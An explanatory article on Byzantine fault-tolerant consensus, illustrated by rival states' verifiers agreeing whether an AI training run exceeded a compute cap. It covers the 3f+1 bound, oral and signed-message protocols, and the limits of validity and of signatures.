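# Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus among rival states' verification systems

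## What problem do rival verifiers have to solve?

Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus is a topic in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages. It concerns how a group can agree on one answer when some members may lie, fall silent or conspire, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Researchers first worked on it for aircraft computers. Central banks and blockchains now run protocols (fixed rules for who sends what to whom, and when to decide) derived from that work.

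Rival states that police an agreement together face a similar task. Each will want its own instruments and analysts and will distrust the others', but they must reach one finding on whether anyone broke the agreement.

### Four states and one training run

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have agreed to cap AI training runs at 10^26 operations. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and an operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Each state runs its own verifier, an automated or human-run system that takes in evidence about compliance (chip logs, power readings, inspectors' notes) and outputs a verdict, here "compliant" or "violation". State A has just finished a large run, and the four verifiers must agree on a single verdict about it.

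The obvious method is a vote. Each verifier sends its verdict to the other three, then counts four votes, including its own. If three or more are for "violation", the verdict is "violation". Otherwise, even in a tie, it is "compliant".

Suppose the evidence is close to the threshold. B's verifier estimates 1.2 × 10^26 operations, C's 1.1 × 10^26 and D's 0.9 × 10^26. All three have done their work properly, but honest readings can differ. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) mention two processors that read a working clock while it advances, so that one gets the old time and the other the new. B and C therefore vote "violation" and D votes "compliant". The government of A controls A's verifier and can make it lie. That verifier sends "violation" to B and "compliant" to C and D.

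| Who counts | Vote from A | Vote from B | Vote from C | Vote from D | Votes for "violation" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | violation | violation | violation | compliant | 3 | violation |
| C | compliant | violation | violation | compliant | 2 | compliant |
| D | compliant | violation | violation | compliant | 2 | compliant |

B now calls for penalties, while C and D consider the matter closed. All three applied the same rule without error, though C's verifier voted "violation" and ended on "compliant". A's government benefits from the resulting quarrel among the other three, in which B appears to be ignoring the common verdict.

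Changing the rule for ties does not help. If a tie counted as "violation", A could play the same trick whenever one honest verifier voted "violation" and two voted "compliant". The trick fails when B, C and D all vote alike, because A's single vote cannot then change the result. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only when the loyal voters are almost evenly divided, in which case neither outcome would be a bad one. The agreement could therefore work with either verdict in a close case, but not if honest verifiers reached different ones.

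Excluding A's verifier from the vote, on the ground that nobody should judge their own case, leaves three voters, any of whom may have reasons to lie about A. With three voters, one can mislead the other two by sending them conflicting votes, even without a tie. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) describes a small example in which a faulty machine sends its two partners different proposals and tells each that it votes for the proposal that partner received. Each partner counts two votes out of three for its proposal, so the two partners carry out different proposals.

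A dishonest verifier does damage by sending different messages to different participants. If every participant had to send the same message to everybody, a majority vote would work as long as more than half were honest, as the textbook chapter *Consensus* points out. Four delegates who raise their hands in one room all see the same votes, but verifiers in four capitals exchange messages over separate lines, so one of them can tell each of the others something different.

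A shared notice board does not guarantee that all states see the same information, because whoever runs it can show different pages to different visitors. Lamport and colleagues discuss the hardware version of this idea, in which all processors read a value from the same wire. A faulty unit can put a marginal signal on the wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

B, C and D could also tell each other what A sent them. C might then learn from B that A voted "violation", although A told C "compliant". Either A sent two different votes or B is misreporting A's vote, and C has no direct way to tell which. Further rounds of messages can sometimes settle the matter. If messages are unsigned, a group that wants to tolerate up to f faulty participants needs a total of n ≥ 3f+1 participants. Four verifiers can therefore tolerate one liar, but only with a better procedure than the vote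 above.

### The terms, and what counts as success

A participant is one party to a protocol, here a verifier. A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol. A's verifier commits one if it lies, sends nothing, or secretly coordinates its votes with D's. Equivocation, the fault in the table, means telling different participants different things about the same matter. *On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Setups* (2021) adds to the definition that each version looks valid on its own. B and C each see nothing wrong with the vote they received from A, because only somebody who holds both votes can see the contradiction.

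An honest participant is one that follows the protocol. The word carries no promise that the participant is right about the facts.

Two tasks recur throughout the theory. In broadcast, one sender sends a value, and all honest participants must receive the same value. In the example, A's verifier reports how many operations the run used. In consensus, every participant starts with its own value, and all honest participants must end with the same one. The four verifiers, for instance, start with four opinions on the run and must reach one verdict. In *What is Consensus?*, Nayak and Abraham (2019) set out three requirements for each task and add that a decision is irrevocable, so B's verifier cannot output "violation" on Monday and withdraw it on Tuesday.

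| Demand | Broadcast of A's operation count | Consensus on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: no two honest participants decide differently | B and C record the same count for A, even if A sent them different ones | B does not output "violation" while C outputs "compliant" |
| Validity: the output bears a proper relation to the honest inputs | If A's verifier is honest, the others record the count it sent | If every honest verifier starts with "violation", the output is "violation" |
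| Termination: every honest participant decides in the end | B, C and D each record some count, even if A sends none | All honest verifiers output a verdict, even if A's stops answering |

How long "in the end" may take depends on what the participants can assume about delays in the messages.

A solution to either broadcast or consensus can be used to solve the other, at least while a known limit on delays holds. With a working broadcast protocol, each verifier broadcasts its vote, so all honest verifiers hold the same list of four votes, and the majority rule that failed above now gives them all the same verdict. To build broadcast from consensus, A's verifier sends its report to everybody, and the group then runs consensus on what each member received. If A's verifier was honest, all honest participants start from the same value, and validity requires them to output it. If it equivocated,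 agreement still ensures that they output one common value.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, called the common list "interactive consistency". They noted that a protocol can produce it without revealing which participants are faulty, so B, C and D may agree on a vote to record for A without establishing that A sent two. A's verifier can still cast a false vote, but it can no longer cast several.

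Without validity, four verifiers could meet the other two demands, to agree and to finish, by always outputting "compliant", whatever the evidence. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit et al., 2023) describes validity as the property that excludes such trivial solutions by defining which decisions are admissible.

The usual validity condition is weak, however. It constrains the outcome only when all honest verifiers start with the same value, so in a split case like the one above it permits either verdict. With only two possible verdicts, the output is still always one that some honest verifier started with. If no honest verifier had started with "compliant", all of them would have started with "violation", and validity would have required "violation" as the output. This guarantee no longer holds if negotiators add a third verdict such as "inconclusive". If two honest verifiers start with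 "violation" and one with "compliant", the protocol could then output "inconclusive", which none of the three chose. To prevent this, negotiators would have to write a stronger validity condition into the rules.

### Where the problem came from

In 1973 NASA asked the research institute SRI for an experimental computer to control an aircraft's safety-critical functions, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. The project, called SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), relied on several machines that did the same work and compared results. The SIFT team found that a broken component could show different symptoms to different machines. Until then, Lamport writes in a note on the 1980 paper, people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. Lamport credits the SIFT team with formulating the problem, Shostak with the four-processor solution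 and the general impossibility result, and Pease with the solution for larger groups. Lamport's own contribution was the solution with digital signatures.

The story of the generals appeared two years later, in a 1982 paper. According to Lamport's note on the paper, the popularity of another computing puzzle, about philosophers around a dinner table, had convinced him that a problem attracts attention when it is told as a story. In this story, several generals surround a city and must agree on one plan, attack or retreat, although they can communicate only by messenger and some of them may be traitors. Lamport first made the generals Albanian, but changed them to Byzantine after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians might object.

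In 1997, a former Boeing employee told Lamport that the company's passenger-plane designers had taken Byzantine faults into account after the employee came across the papers on the problem in 1986. The employee said that their colleagues working on military aircraft and the space station did not understand the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The flight controls of the Boeing 777 and 787 use Byzantine fault tolerance, as do some blockchains, whose participants must agree on the next batch of transactions.

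States already share a Byzantine fault-tolerant system for payments called mBridge, on which banks settle cross-border transfers in digital central-bank money. According to the Bank for International Settlements brochure *Project mBridge Update* (2023), the platform runs a consensus protocol called Dashing, in which only the central banks' machines take part. Its four founders, the monetary authorities of Thailand, the United Arab Emirates, China and Hong Kong, each deployed one such machine. Four is the smallest group that can tolerate one dishonest member, although China and Hong Kong belong to the same sovereign state. Wu (2026), in *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform's largest transfers yet*, reported that Bank of China had made two transfers over the platform of more than US$1.7 billion each.

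### What the theory takes for granted

The proofs rest on assumptions that are easy to grant for processors in one aircraft. Rival states may break at least four of them.

1. The designers know a bound f on the number of faulty participants. Pease and colleagues start from a group in which at most a given number are faulty, though nobody knows which. The four states would have to settle on "at most one liar" before the first case arises, and if a second verifier lies, the guarantees lapse.

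2. Failures are separate enough for a count to mean something. Liars may conspire as much as they like, because the definition of a Byzantine fault includes collusion, but there must never be more than f of them. If A's government can put pressure on D's, or if C and D bought their software from one supplier, a single cause can corrupt two verifiers at once.

3. Honest participants judge correctly. A machine in a payment system checks whether the payer has enough money, and any two sound machines with the same ledger get the same answer. A verifier that estimates operations from power readings can follow every step of the protocol and still be wrong. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, call this an epistemic fault, and warn that several participants may make the same mistake together if they share models, tools or evidence.

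4. Everybody honest wants a common answer. Half an army attacking alone would be worse off than if all had attacked or all had retreated, so a loyal general has good reason to obey a plan that he voted against. In the example, C's verifier may vote "violation" and see the protocol output "compliant". C's government must then treat the run as compliant, whatever its own intelligence service believes.

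Lamport and colleagues also assume that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. They acknowledge that lines can fail in real systems, and that under the basic protocol, without signatures, the failure of a line between two processors looks just like the failure of one of them. If the line between A and B goes dead, B cannot tell from the silence alone whether A's verifier has stopped answering or somebody has cut the cable.

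## Why can one liar defeat three participants but not four?

With three participants, an honest one can discover that somebody is lying but cannot tell who. Suppose A's verifier has to broadcast its finding on a training run to B and C. A tells B "violation", but C may have received a different message, so B asks C, who reports that A said "compliant". B would receive these same messages whether A sent conflicting findings or C misreported what A said.

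| Who lies | A sends to B | A sends to C | C reports to B | What B must record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | violation | violation | "A said compliant" | "violation", because A is honest (validity) |
| A | violation | compliant | "A said compliant" | whatever C records (agreement) |

B holds the same two messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. If C is the liar, validity requires B to record "violation", so B must record "violation" whenever A sends it that word, whatever C reports. Likewise, C must record "compliant" whenever A sends it "compliant", because B might be misreporting an honest A. If A is the liar, B therefore records "violation" and C records "compliant", even though each did what validity required.

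Lamport and colleagues describe the three-participant case as a commander, A, sending an order to two lieutenants, B and C. The messages are "oral", by which they mean that the sender controls the whole content, so C can tell B anything about what A said, and B cannot check.

### From a plausible story to a proof

After giving this argument, Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning". They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong than in this one. The argument has a gap because it covers only one message from A and one report from C. A real protocol could go on for a hundred rounds, with B and C questioning each other and A about everything anyone had said, and the liar might eventually contradict itself.

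Later work supports this warning. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, reported a flaw in another team's algorithm for this problem. They found it while formally verifying the algorithm, which had been published with a proof of correctness. Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, had AI agents restate existing consensus protocols for the proof checker Lean, which revealed four previously unreported flaws. One of them lets two machines carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders. Those protocols only have to cope with machines that crash, which is easier than coping with machines that lie.

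Pease and colleagues had already proved the three-participant result in 1980, with a proof that allows for infinitely many rounds. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt gave a shorter proof in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (1986). According to *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a retrospective on Lynch's work, researchers had noticed the number 3f+1 recurring in problems such as agreement, clock synchronisation and the "firing squad" problem, where all participants must act at the same moment. The 1986 paper used one method to prove the bound for five such problems.

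The version for broadcast below follows Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3*. Suppose somebody has a protocol that lets three verifiers tolerate one liar. A protocol is software, so nothing prevents anyone from installing it on six machines, two for each verifier, and connecting them in a ring:

A – B – C′ – A′ – B′ – C – (back to A)

Each machine is designed to exchange messages with two others, and in the ring it does. B, for example, has neighbours labelled A and C, and cannot detect that its C comes from the second set. A starts with "compliant" and A′ with "violation". Any two neighbours in the ring receive exactly the messages they might receive in a group of three with one liar, so the protocol's guarantees for groups of three apply to them, even though the designer guaranteed nothing about a ring of six.

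- A and B could be two honest verifiers facing a lying C. This C runs the other four machines in its own basement, letting A talk to the machine C and B to the machine C′. Since A is honest and sent "compliant", B must output "compliant".
- A′ and C′ could be two honest verifiers facing a lying B that runs the other four machines. Since A′ is honest and sent "violation", C′ must output "violation".
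- B and C′ could be two honest verifiers facing a lying A, which shows one of them the machine A and the other the machine A′. They must output the same verdict.

These demands contradict one another, so no such protocol exists. The number of rounds makes no difference, because the machines in the liar's basement can keep running as long as the protocol does. The liar doesn't have to be clever, because it only needs to run four copies of the protocol faithfully. It can do this with any protocol.

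The liar must be able to imitate the other participants. *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n≤3f* (2019), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, gives the modern reading of the bound, which is that it holds if the adversary can simulate n+f participants, four in this case. Digital signatures remove that ability because a lying C cannot sign messages as B′.

### What the fourth participant adds

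Lamport and colleagues call their procedure for one liar OM(1), for "oral messages". It has three steps.

1. The sender sends its value to the other three.
2. Each of the three passes on the value it received to the other two.
3. Each of the three now holds three copies of the value, one direct and two relayed. It records the value that appears at least twice, or a default agreed beforehand if there is none. A missing message also counts as the default.

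A broadcasts the number of operations in its training run, in units of 10^26. In the upper part of the table, A is honest and sends 1.2 to everybody, while D lies, telling B that A said 0.8 and C that A said 0.9. In the lower part, A lies, sending 0.8 to B and 1.2 to C and D. "B's copy" is the count B claims to have received from A.

| Liar | Who decides | B's copy | C's copy | D's copy | Count recorded for A |
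|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| D | C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| A | B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A | C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A | D | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If D lies, B and C each have two true copies against one false one. If A lies, the other three all relay truthfully and end up with the same three copies, so any rule they all apply gives them the same result. If A had sent 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, no count would have had a majority and all three would have recorded the default. Taking the median, 1.0, would also have produced agreement. In a group of three, B has only two copies and cannot choose between them by majority when they differ.

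In the lower part of the table, B can work out that A lied, because C and D both report a different count from the one A sent to B, and they cannot both be liars. Only B reports a different count to C and D, so they cannot tell whether A or B lied.

OM(1) prevents the disagreement that arose in the vote on A's training run, when A's verifier sent "violation" to B and "compliant" to C and D, and B reached a different verdict from the other two. If every verifier broadcasts its vote by OM(1), B, C and D all record A's vote as "compliant". Each then counts only two of the four votes for "violation" and concludes "compliant". This takes nine messages for each verifier's vote, or 36 in total, compared with 12 when the verifiers simply send their votes to one another.

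### More liars

For m liars the procedure is OM(m), which Lamport and colleagues define in terms of itself. In OM(0), the sender sends its value and everybody uses what they receive. For any larger m:

1. The sender sends its value to the n−1 others.
2. Each of them acts as the sender in OM(m−1) to pass on what it received to the remaining n−2.
3. Each of them takes the majority of the n−1 values it now holds, or the default.

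In OM(2), the participants compare what B told each of them about A's message rather than simply believing B. For example, D may receive the message "B told C that A said 1.2".

The proof that OM(m) works for n > 3m is by induction, assuming that OM(m−1) works. The easy case is when the sender is a liar. At most m−1 liars then remain among the other n−1 participants, and n−1 is more than 3(m−1), so OM(m−1) can handle every relay broadcast in step 2. All honest participants therefore hold identical lists of n−1 values and compute the same majority.

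An honest sender is, oddly, the harder case to prove. All m liars are then among the relayers, one more than OM(m−1) can tolerate in general. But agreement follows from validity when the sender is honest, so the proof only has to show that every honest participant records the value the sender sent. Lamport and colleagues prove in a separate lemma that OM(m) delivers an honest sender's value despite k liars as long as n > 2k+m.

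The proof of the lemma is also by induction. The lemma holds for OM(0) because an honest sender's value arrives directly. For larger m, each honest receiver relays the value by OM(m−1) in a group of n−1. If n is greater than 2k+m, then n−1 is greater than 2k+(m−1), so the lemma for m−1 applies and every honest receiver's relay arrives correctly. Since n−1 is also greater than 2k, most of the n−1 receivers are honest, and the true value wins the majority in step 3. Setting k = m turns the condition into n > 3m.

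With seven participants and two liars, there are two cases. If the sender is honest, the lemma requires 7 > 2·2+2 for the full group and 6 > 2·2+1 for the relays, and both hold. If the sender lies, one liar remains among the other six participants, and OM(1) requires only four.

The number of messages rises steeply as participants and liars are added. With seven participants and two liars (n = 7, m = 2), the sender sends 6 messages. Each of the 6 receivers relays to 5 others, which makes 30. Each of those 30 messages goes on to 4 more participants, which makes 120. Broadcasting one value takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages, and a vote in which all seven broadcast takes 1,092. With ten participants and three liars, a single broadcast takes 3,609.

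Computers can exchange 156 short messages in a moment, but if the verifiers are teams of people who must clear every message with their capitals, the number of rounds may matter more. OM(m) needs m+1 rounds, so three for two liars, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that no solution can always finish in fewer. Dolev et al. (1982) found a way to limit the message traffic. Their procedure uses no signatures and also works with 3f+1 participants, but the total length of its messages grows only as a polynomial in n and f. It takes 2f+3 rounds, or seven for two liars.

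OM(m) also assumes a direct line between every two participants, and rivals may not have one. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Distributed Algorithms* (2009) give the exact condition for a network with missing lines. Besides n > 3f, disconnecting the network must require removing more than 2f participants. (A network with no missing lines counts as disconnected once only one participant is left.) Suppose A and C refuse direct contact in a group of four. Removing B and D then separates them, but tolerating even one liar requires a network that takes at least three removals to disconnect. Adding a fifth verifier, E, with lines to all the others would solve this. A could send each message to C through B, D and E, at most one of whom lies, and C would accept the majority version.

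### Why fewer than 3f+1 never suffice

The ring of six machines rules out agreement among three participants when one is a liar. It does not directly rule out agreement in larger groups, such as six participants with two liars, where two-thirds are still honest but more honest participants can compare messages.

Suppose a protocol lets six verifiers tolerate two liars. Three parties, X, Y and Z, could then use it among themselves. Each party runs two of the six verifiers on its own computer and gives both its own starting verdict. When a verifier run by X has a message for one run by Y, X sends it to Y. Messages between X's two verifiers stay on X's computer. At the end, each party adopts the verdict that its verifiers output.

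If Z lies, it can corrupt only the two verifiers it runs, and the protocol tolerates two corrupt verifiers. The four verifiers run by X and Y therefore all output the same verdict, so X and Y agree. If X and Y both started with "violation", so did their four verifiers, and validity requires those verifiers to output "violation". So three parties would have reached consensus despite one liar.

The ring rules that out for consensus as well as for broadcast. In a version from MIT OpenCourseWare, all three machines of one set start with 0 and all three of the other start with 1. Two neighbours from the first set must output 0, two from the second must output 1, and two neighbours from different sets must agree. These requirements again contradict each other, so the protocol for six cannot exist.

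The same construction works for any n from 3 to 3f, because a group of that size can always be divided into three parts with at least one and at most f members each. Five verifiers with two liars, for example, divide into two, two and one. Since OM(m) works for 3f+1 or more participants, 3f+1 is the exact minimum. In the proof, three generals simulate all the participants in the supposed protocol, which requires only that one party can control several participants. This is a problem for states that hope to gain safety by adding machines.

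With only two participants, broadcast is trivial. B records whatever A sends. If A is honest, that value is right, and if A lies, there is no other honest participant for B to disagree with. Consensus between two is still impossible, as MIT OpenCourseWare shows. Suppose A starts with "compliant" and B with "violation". A might be a liar, which would leave B as the only honest participant, so validity requires B to output its own starting verdict. A must do the same, since B might be a liar. If both are honest, they therefore output different verdicts. Broadcasting both verdicts and taking a majority does not help, because one honest vote out of two is not a majority.

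### Settling for less

Negotiators might ask for approximate rather than exact agreement. Two rivals who cannot agree on one operation count could perhaps accept counts that differ by a few per cent. Lamport and colleagues use an argument about the time of an attack to show that approximate agreement is no easier to reach.

Suppose three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, had a method for agreeing approximately on a time. The commander names a time, and loyal lieutenants always end up with times within 10 minutes of each other, and within 10 minutes of the commander's time if the commander is loyal. They could then use this method to agree exactly on whether to attack or retreat. The commander sends 1:00 for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks what the other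 lieutenant decided and does the same, or retreats if the other is also undecided.

If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant gets a time within 10 minutes of 1:00 or 2:00 and decides at once, without asking a colleague who might lie. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times lie within 10 minutes of each other, so one cannot have 1:10 while the other has 1:50. Either both decide at once and make the same decision, or at least one asks the other and gets an honest answer. If neither has decided, both retreat. Three generals would thus have reached exact agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible, so the approximate method cannot exist either. The simulation argument extends this result to any group of up to 3f generals.

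The size of the tolerance hardly matters. With an hour's tolerance, the commander could send times six hours apart.

Relaxing the requirements in other ways does not lower the bound. MIT OpenCourseWare covers a validity condition that applies only when every participant is honest, and agreement still takes 3f+1 participants. Crusader agreement lets honest verifiers abstain, as long as no two of them output opposite verdicts, so B may output "violation" while C outputs no verdict. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤1/3 Error is Impossible for n≤3f* (2021) shows that this also needs more than 3f participants. In the ring, validity still forces opposite verdicts, because B must output "compliant" and C′ must output "violation".

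The same post covers protocols that flip coins and may occasionally fail. In any run of the ring, at least one of the three requirements on neighbouring machines is not met. The three chances of failure therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of those chances is 1/3 or more. Whatever protocol three verifiers adopt, a single liar can, in some situation, make it fail at least a third of the time.

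## How far do digital signatures lower the number?

Three verifiers cannot tolerate one liar if the liar can misreport what another verifier said. Digital signatures prevent this. Each verifier creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everybody. It computes a signature from a message and its private key, and anybody with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message.

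Lamport and colleagues add signatures to their model by assuming that nobody can forge an honest participant's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and that anybody can check a signature. They assume nothing about the liars' signatures, so liars may share their keys and sign for one another. Pease and colleagues had already noted in 1980 that a liar can misreport its own value and refuse to relay what others sent, but cannot relay an altered version without being detected.

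### Three verifiers, one liar

Lamport and colleagues call their procedure for one liar SM(1), where SM stands for "signed messages". Suppose A's verifier has to broadcast its finding on a training run to B and C.

1. A signs its finding and sends it to B and C.
2. B and C each forward the signed finding to the other.
3. Each lists the different findings it holds with A's signature. If there is exactly one, it records that finding. If there is none, or more than one, it records a default agreed beforehand.

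| Who lies | A sends to B | A sends to C | What the honest receivers hold | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "violation", signed | "compliant", signed | B and C both hold both findings | B and C record the default |
| C | "violation", signed | "violation", signed | B holds only "violation" | B records "violation" |

Without signatures, B could not tell these cases apart, because C could falsely claim that A had said "compliant". With signatures, C has to show A's signature on that finding, which C cannot do if A never signed it. If A did sign both findings, B and C know that A lied, since nobody else could have produced the two signatures. They can also show both signed findings to other states as evidence for any penalty.

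The procedure also needs a rule about timing. Suppose A sends nothing in the first round and then, in the second, sends "violation" to B alone. B now holds a signed finding and C holds none. B has no further round in which to pass it on, so the two record different things. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) prevents this by having a receiver in the second round accept a finding only if it bears A's signature and someone else's. A cannot supply the second signature alone, so B ignores the late message. If C has signed the finding, B accepts it, and C already has it.

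### Any number of liars

The same rule works for f liars if the protocol runs for f+1 rounds. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (1982; full version 1983), Dolev and Strong made explicit that a value arriving in round k counts only if k different participants have signed it. With that rule included, SM(f) works as follows.

1. In round 1, the sender signs its finding and sends it to everybody.
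2. In round k, a participant accepts a finding if it bears k different signatures, including the sender's. If the finding is new to the participant and another round remains, the participant adds its own signature and sends the finding to everybody who has not yet signed.
3. After round f+1, each participant applies the same rule as in SM(1) to the findings it has accepted.

An honest sender signs only one finding. Everybody receives it in round 1, and nobody can forge another, so validity holds.

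The proof must show that all honest participants accept the same set of findings even if the sender is a liar. Suppose B is honest and accepts a finding in round k. If k is at most f, B signs the finding and sends it on, and every honest participant that did not already have it receives it in the next round with k+1 signatures. If k is f+1, the finding bears f+1 signatures. At most f of the signers are liars, so at least one is honest and sent the finding to everybody when it signed. In both cases, all honest participants accept the finding. The argument does not require the honest participants to outnumber the liars.

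If three of five verifiers, A, B and C, are liars, then f is 3 and the protocol runs for four rounds. In round 1, A sends "compliant" to D and E. The liars also prepare a "violation" message with their three signatures and hold it back. If they show it to D in round 4, D rejects it, because a message arriving in that round needs four signatures and the liars have only three keys. If they show it to D in round 3, D accepts it, adds a fourth signature and sends it to E, who accepts it in round 4. D and E then both hold two contradictory findings from A, so they record the default.

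Broadcast therefore works for any number f of liars. Agreement is only a problem in groups of at least f+2 members, because f liars in a smaller group would leave at most one honest participant, who would have no other honest participant to disagree with.

Dolev and Strong also reduced the number of messages. A participant needs to relay only the first two findings it accepts, since two contradictory findings are enough to show that the sender lied. In a group of seven, each honest participant therefore sends at most 12 messages per broadcast, and all honest participants together send at most 84, however many liars the protocol is meant to tolerate. The unsigned procedure, OM(2), takes 156 messages to tolerate two liars.

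Signatures also reduce the need for direct communication. Without them, if A and C refuse direct contact in a group of four verifiers (A, B, C and D), the group needs a fifth to tolerate one liar. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues require only that the honest participants remain connected to one another. If B lies, A can still reach C through D, and if D lies, through B. A dishonest relay can withhold A's message but cannot change it. Reaching agreement in this example takes three rounds instead of two.

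### Why the rounds cannot be fewer

Protocols that use unsigned messages were already known to need f+1 rounds. Dolev and Strong proved that the same is true for every kind of message, including signed ones, as long as the group has at least f+2 members and the protocol must always finish in a fixed number of rounds.

With three verifiers, one of which may lie, one round of messages cannot guarantee agreement. If an honest A sends "violation" to B and C, B must record "violation". If a dishonest A sends "violation" to B and nothing to C, B sees the same thing and again records "violation". To agree with B, C must therefore record "violation" when it hears nothing from A. The same reasoning with "compliant" requires C to record "compliant" when it hears nothing, and C cannot do both. Signatures do not help, because the liar only withholds a message.

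For larger f, Dolev and Strong start with a run of the protocol in which everybody is honest and change one message at a time until the sender sends nothing. At least one honest participant fails to notice each change, so the output has to stay the same throughout. It therefore cannot depend on what the sender wanted to say.

For human verifiers, each round may be slow. Lamport and colleagues calculate the wait for a message with k signatures as k times the sum of the longest message delay and the largest difference between two clocks. If a capital may take 24 hours to clear a message and clocks may differ by an hour, a protocol that tolerates two liars has to wait 75 hours, because its messages can carry up to three signatures.

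Protocols that flip coins can take fewer than f+1 rounds on average. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents one for 2f+1 participants that averages ten rounds, whatever f is, if the adversary has to choose the liars in advance. A handful of states would gain nothing from it, because SM(f) needs only two rounds for one liar and three for two.

### Why a verdict needs an honest majority

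With signed messages, the number of liars a group can tolerate depends on the task. In broadcast, where one sender has a finding to deliver, the problem is solvable for any number of liars, as Lamport and colleagues wrote in 1982. Consensus, where every verifier starts with its own verdict, requires the liars to number less than half the group. Lamport gave this limit in a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, writing that tolerating n faults takes 2n+1 processors, and Dufay and Wattenhofer (2026) also require a minority of liars in *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI*.

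Two states cannot reach consensus, with or without signatures, because validity requires each to keep its own verdict in case the other is lying. Suppose A's verifier finds a violation and B's does not, and they exchange signed verdicts. If B's verifier had also found a violation, a dishonest B could still send A the same messages by signing a false verdict of "compliant" and otherwise following the protocol. B would sign with its own key, so it would not need to forge a signature. A cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must output "violation" in both. By the same reasoning, B must output "compliant", so the two states disagree even when both are honest.

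The argument extends to groups. Suppose two of four verifiers may lie, A and B start with "violation", and C and D start with "compliant". A and B must keep their verdict because C and D might be the two liars, and C and D must keep theirs for the same reason. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) gives this proof for two groups of f members each. The proof also covers smaller groups, because any set of 2 to 2f participants can be divided into two groups of at most f. Consensus therefore needs at least 2f+1 participants.

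With signatures, 2f+1 participants are also enough to tolerate f liars. Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, uses the familiar method of broadcasting every vote and taking the majority. Signed broadcasts work despite any number of liars, so all honest participants end up with the same list of votes. If the f+1 honest participants all started with "violation", that vote has a majority on the list. Three verifiers can thus reach a verdict despite one liar, and five despite two.

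An honest majority can also survive an accusation that nobody can resolve. Suppose up to two of five verifiers are faulty, and C signs a statement that D has broken the protocol. Dufay and Wattenhofer use the fact that an honest participant accuses only a faulty one, so at least one of C and D must be faulty. The others can set both aside without deciding who is at fault, leaving three verifiers, of which at most one is faulty. This works only for accusations about conduct in the protocol, such as a missing message. If one verifier accuses another of lying because they read the evidence differently, the accused may be honest.

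Negotiators could avoid the 2f+1 bound by accepting a weaker validity condition, which fixes the outcome only if every participant is honest and all start with the same verdict. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2025) discusses this condition. With signatures and timely delivery, consensus under it tolerates any number of liars below n. Two states could adopt the rule that the verdict is "violation" if both vote for it and "compliant" otherwise. They would always agree, but a lying B could overrule an honest A every time. Constantinescu and colleagues prove that if the protocol must also cope with late messages, the 2f+1 bound returns, so the liars must number less than half the group.

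Another way around the limit is to stop participants from inventing their starting values. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer point out in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) that, when messages arrive on time, consensus can tolerate any number of liars only if an outside source signs the initial values. If that source gives A and B the same signed reading, B cannot claim to have received a different one. Nuclear negotiators pursued a similar idea with sensors that sign their own data. Such signatures help only when the dispute is about what the instrument recorded, because two verifiers can still draw different conclusions from the same reading.

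### What a signature does not prove

A signature ties a statement to a key, but the statement may still be false. If A's training run used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and A's verifier signs a report of 0.8 × 10^26, SM(f) will deliver the false count to everyone. Lamport and colleagues likewise note that when an input device is faulty, the protocol can guarantee only that all processors use the same input.

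Dufay and Wattenhofer explain that if at most f verifiers lie, f+1 signatures on "violation" prove that at least one honest verifier voted for it. Those signatures do not prove that the group settled on that verdict. Suppose B honestly votes "violation", C honestly votes "compliant", and A signs both. Each verdict then has signatures from two of the three verifiers. Anyone who sees both pairs can tell that A equivocated, but someone who sees only one pair cannot.

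Signatures do not show when a message arrived, which is a further difficulty for states that did not take part or that read the record afterwards. In the example with three liars among five, A, B and C could produce "violation" with their three genuine signatures a month later and insist that it had arrived in round 3, while D would deny it. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) notes that the broadcast protocol therefore fails to convince outsiders who were offline once half or more of the participants may be liars. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) treats agreement that outsiders can verify as a stronger requirement than agreement among the participants.

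Lamport devised signed messages for aircraft computers, where a signature had to resist only random malfunction and multiplying the message by a secret number was enough. Rival states must plan for what Lamport and colleagues call a "malicious intelligence", which may try to break the signature scheme or steal a key.

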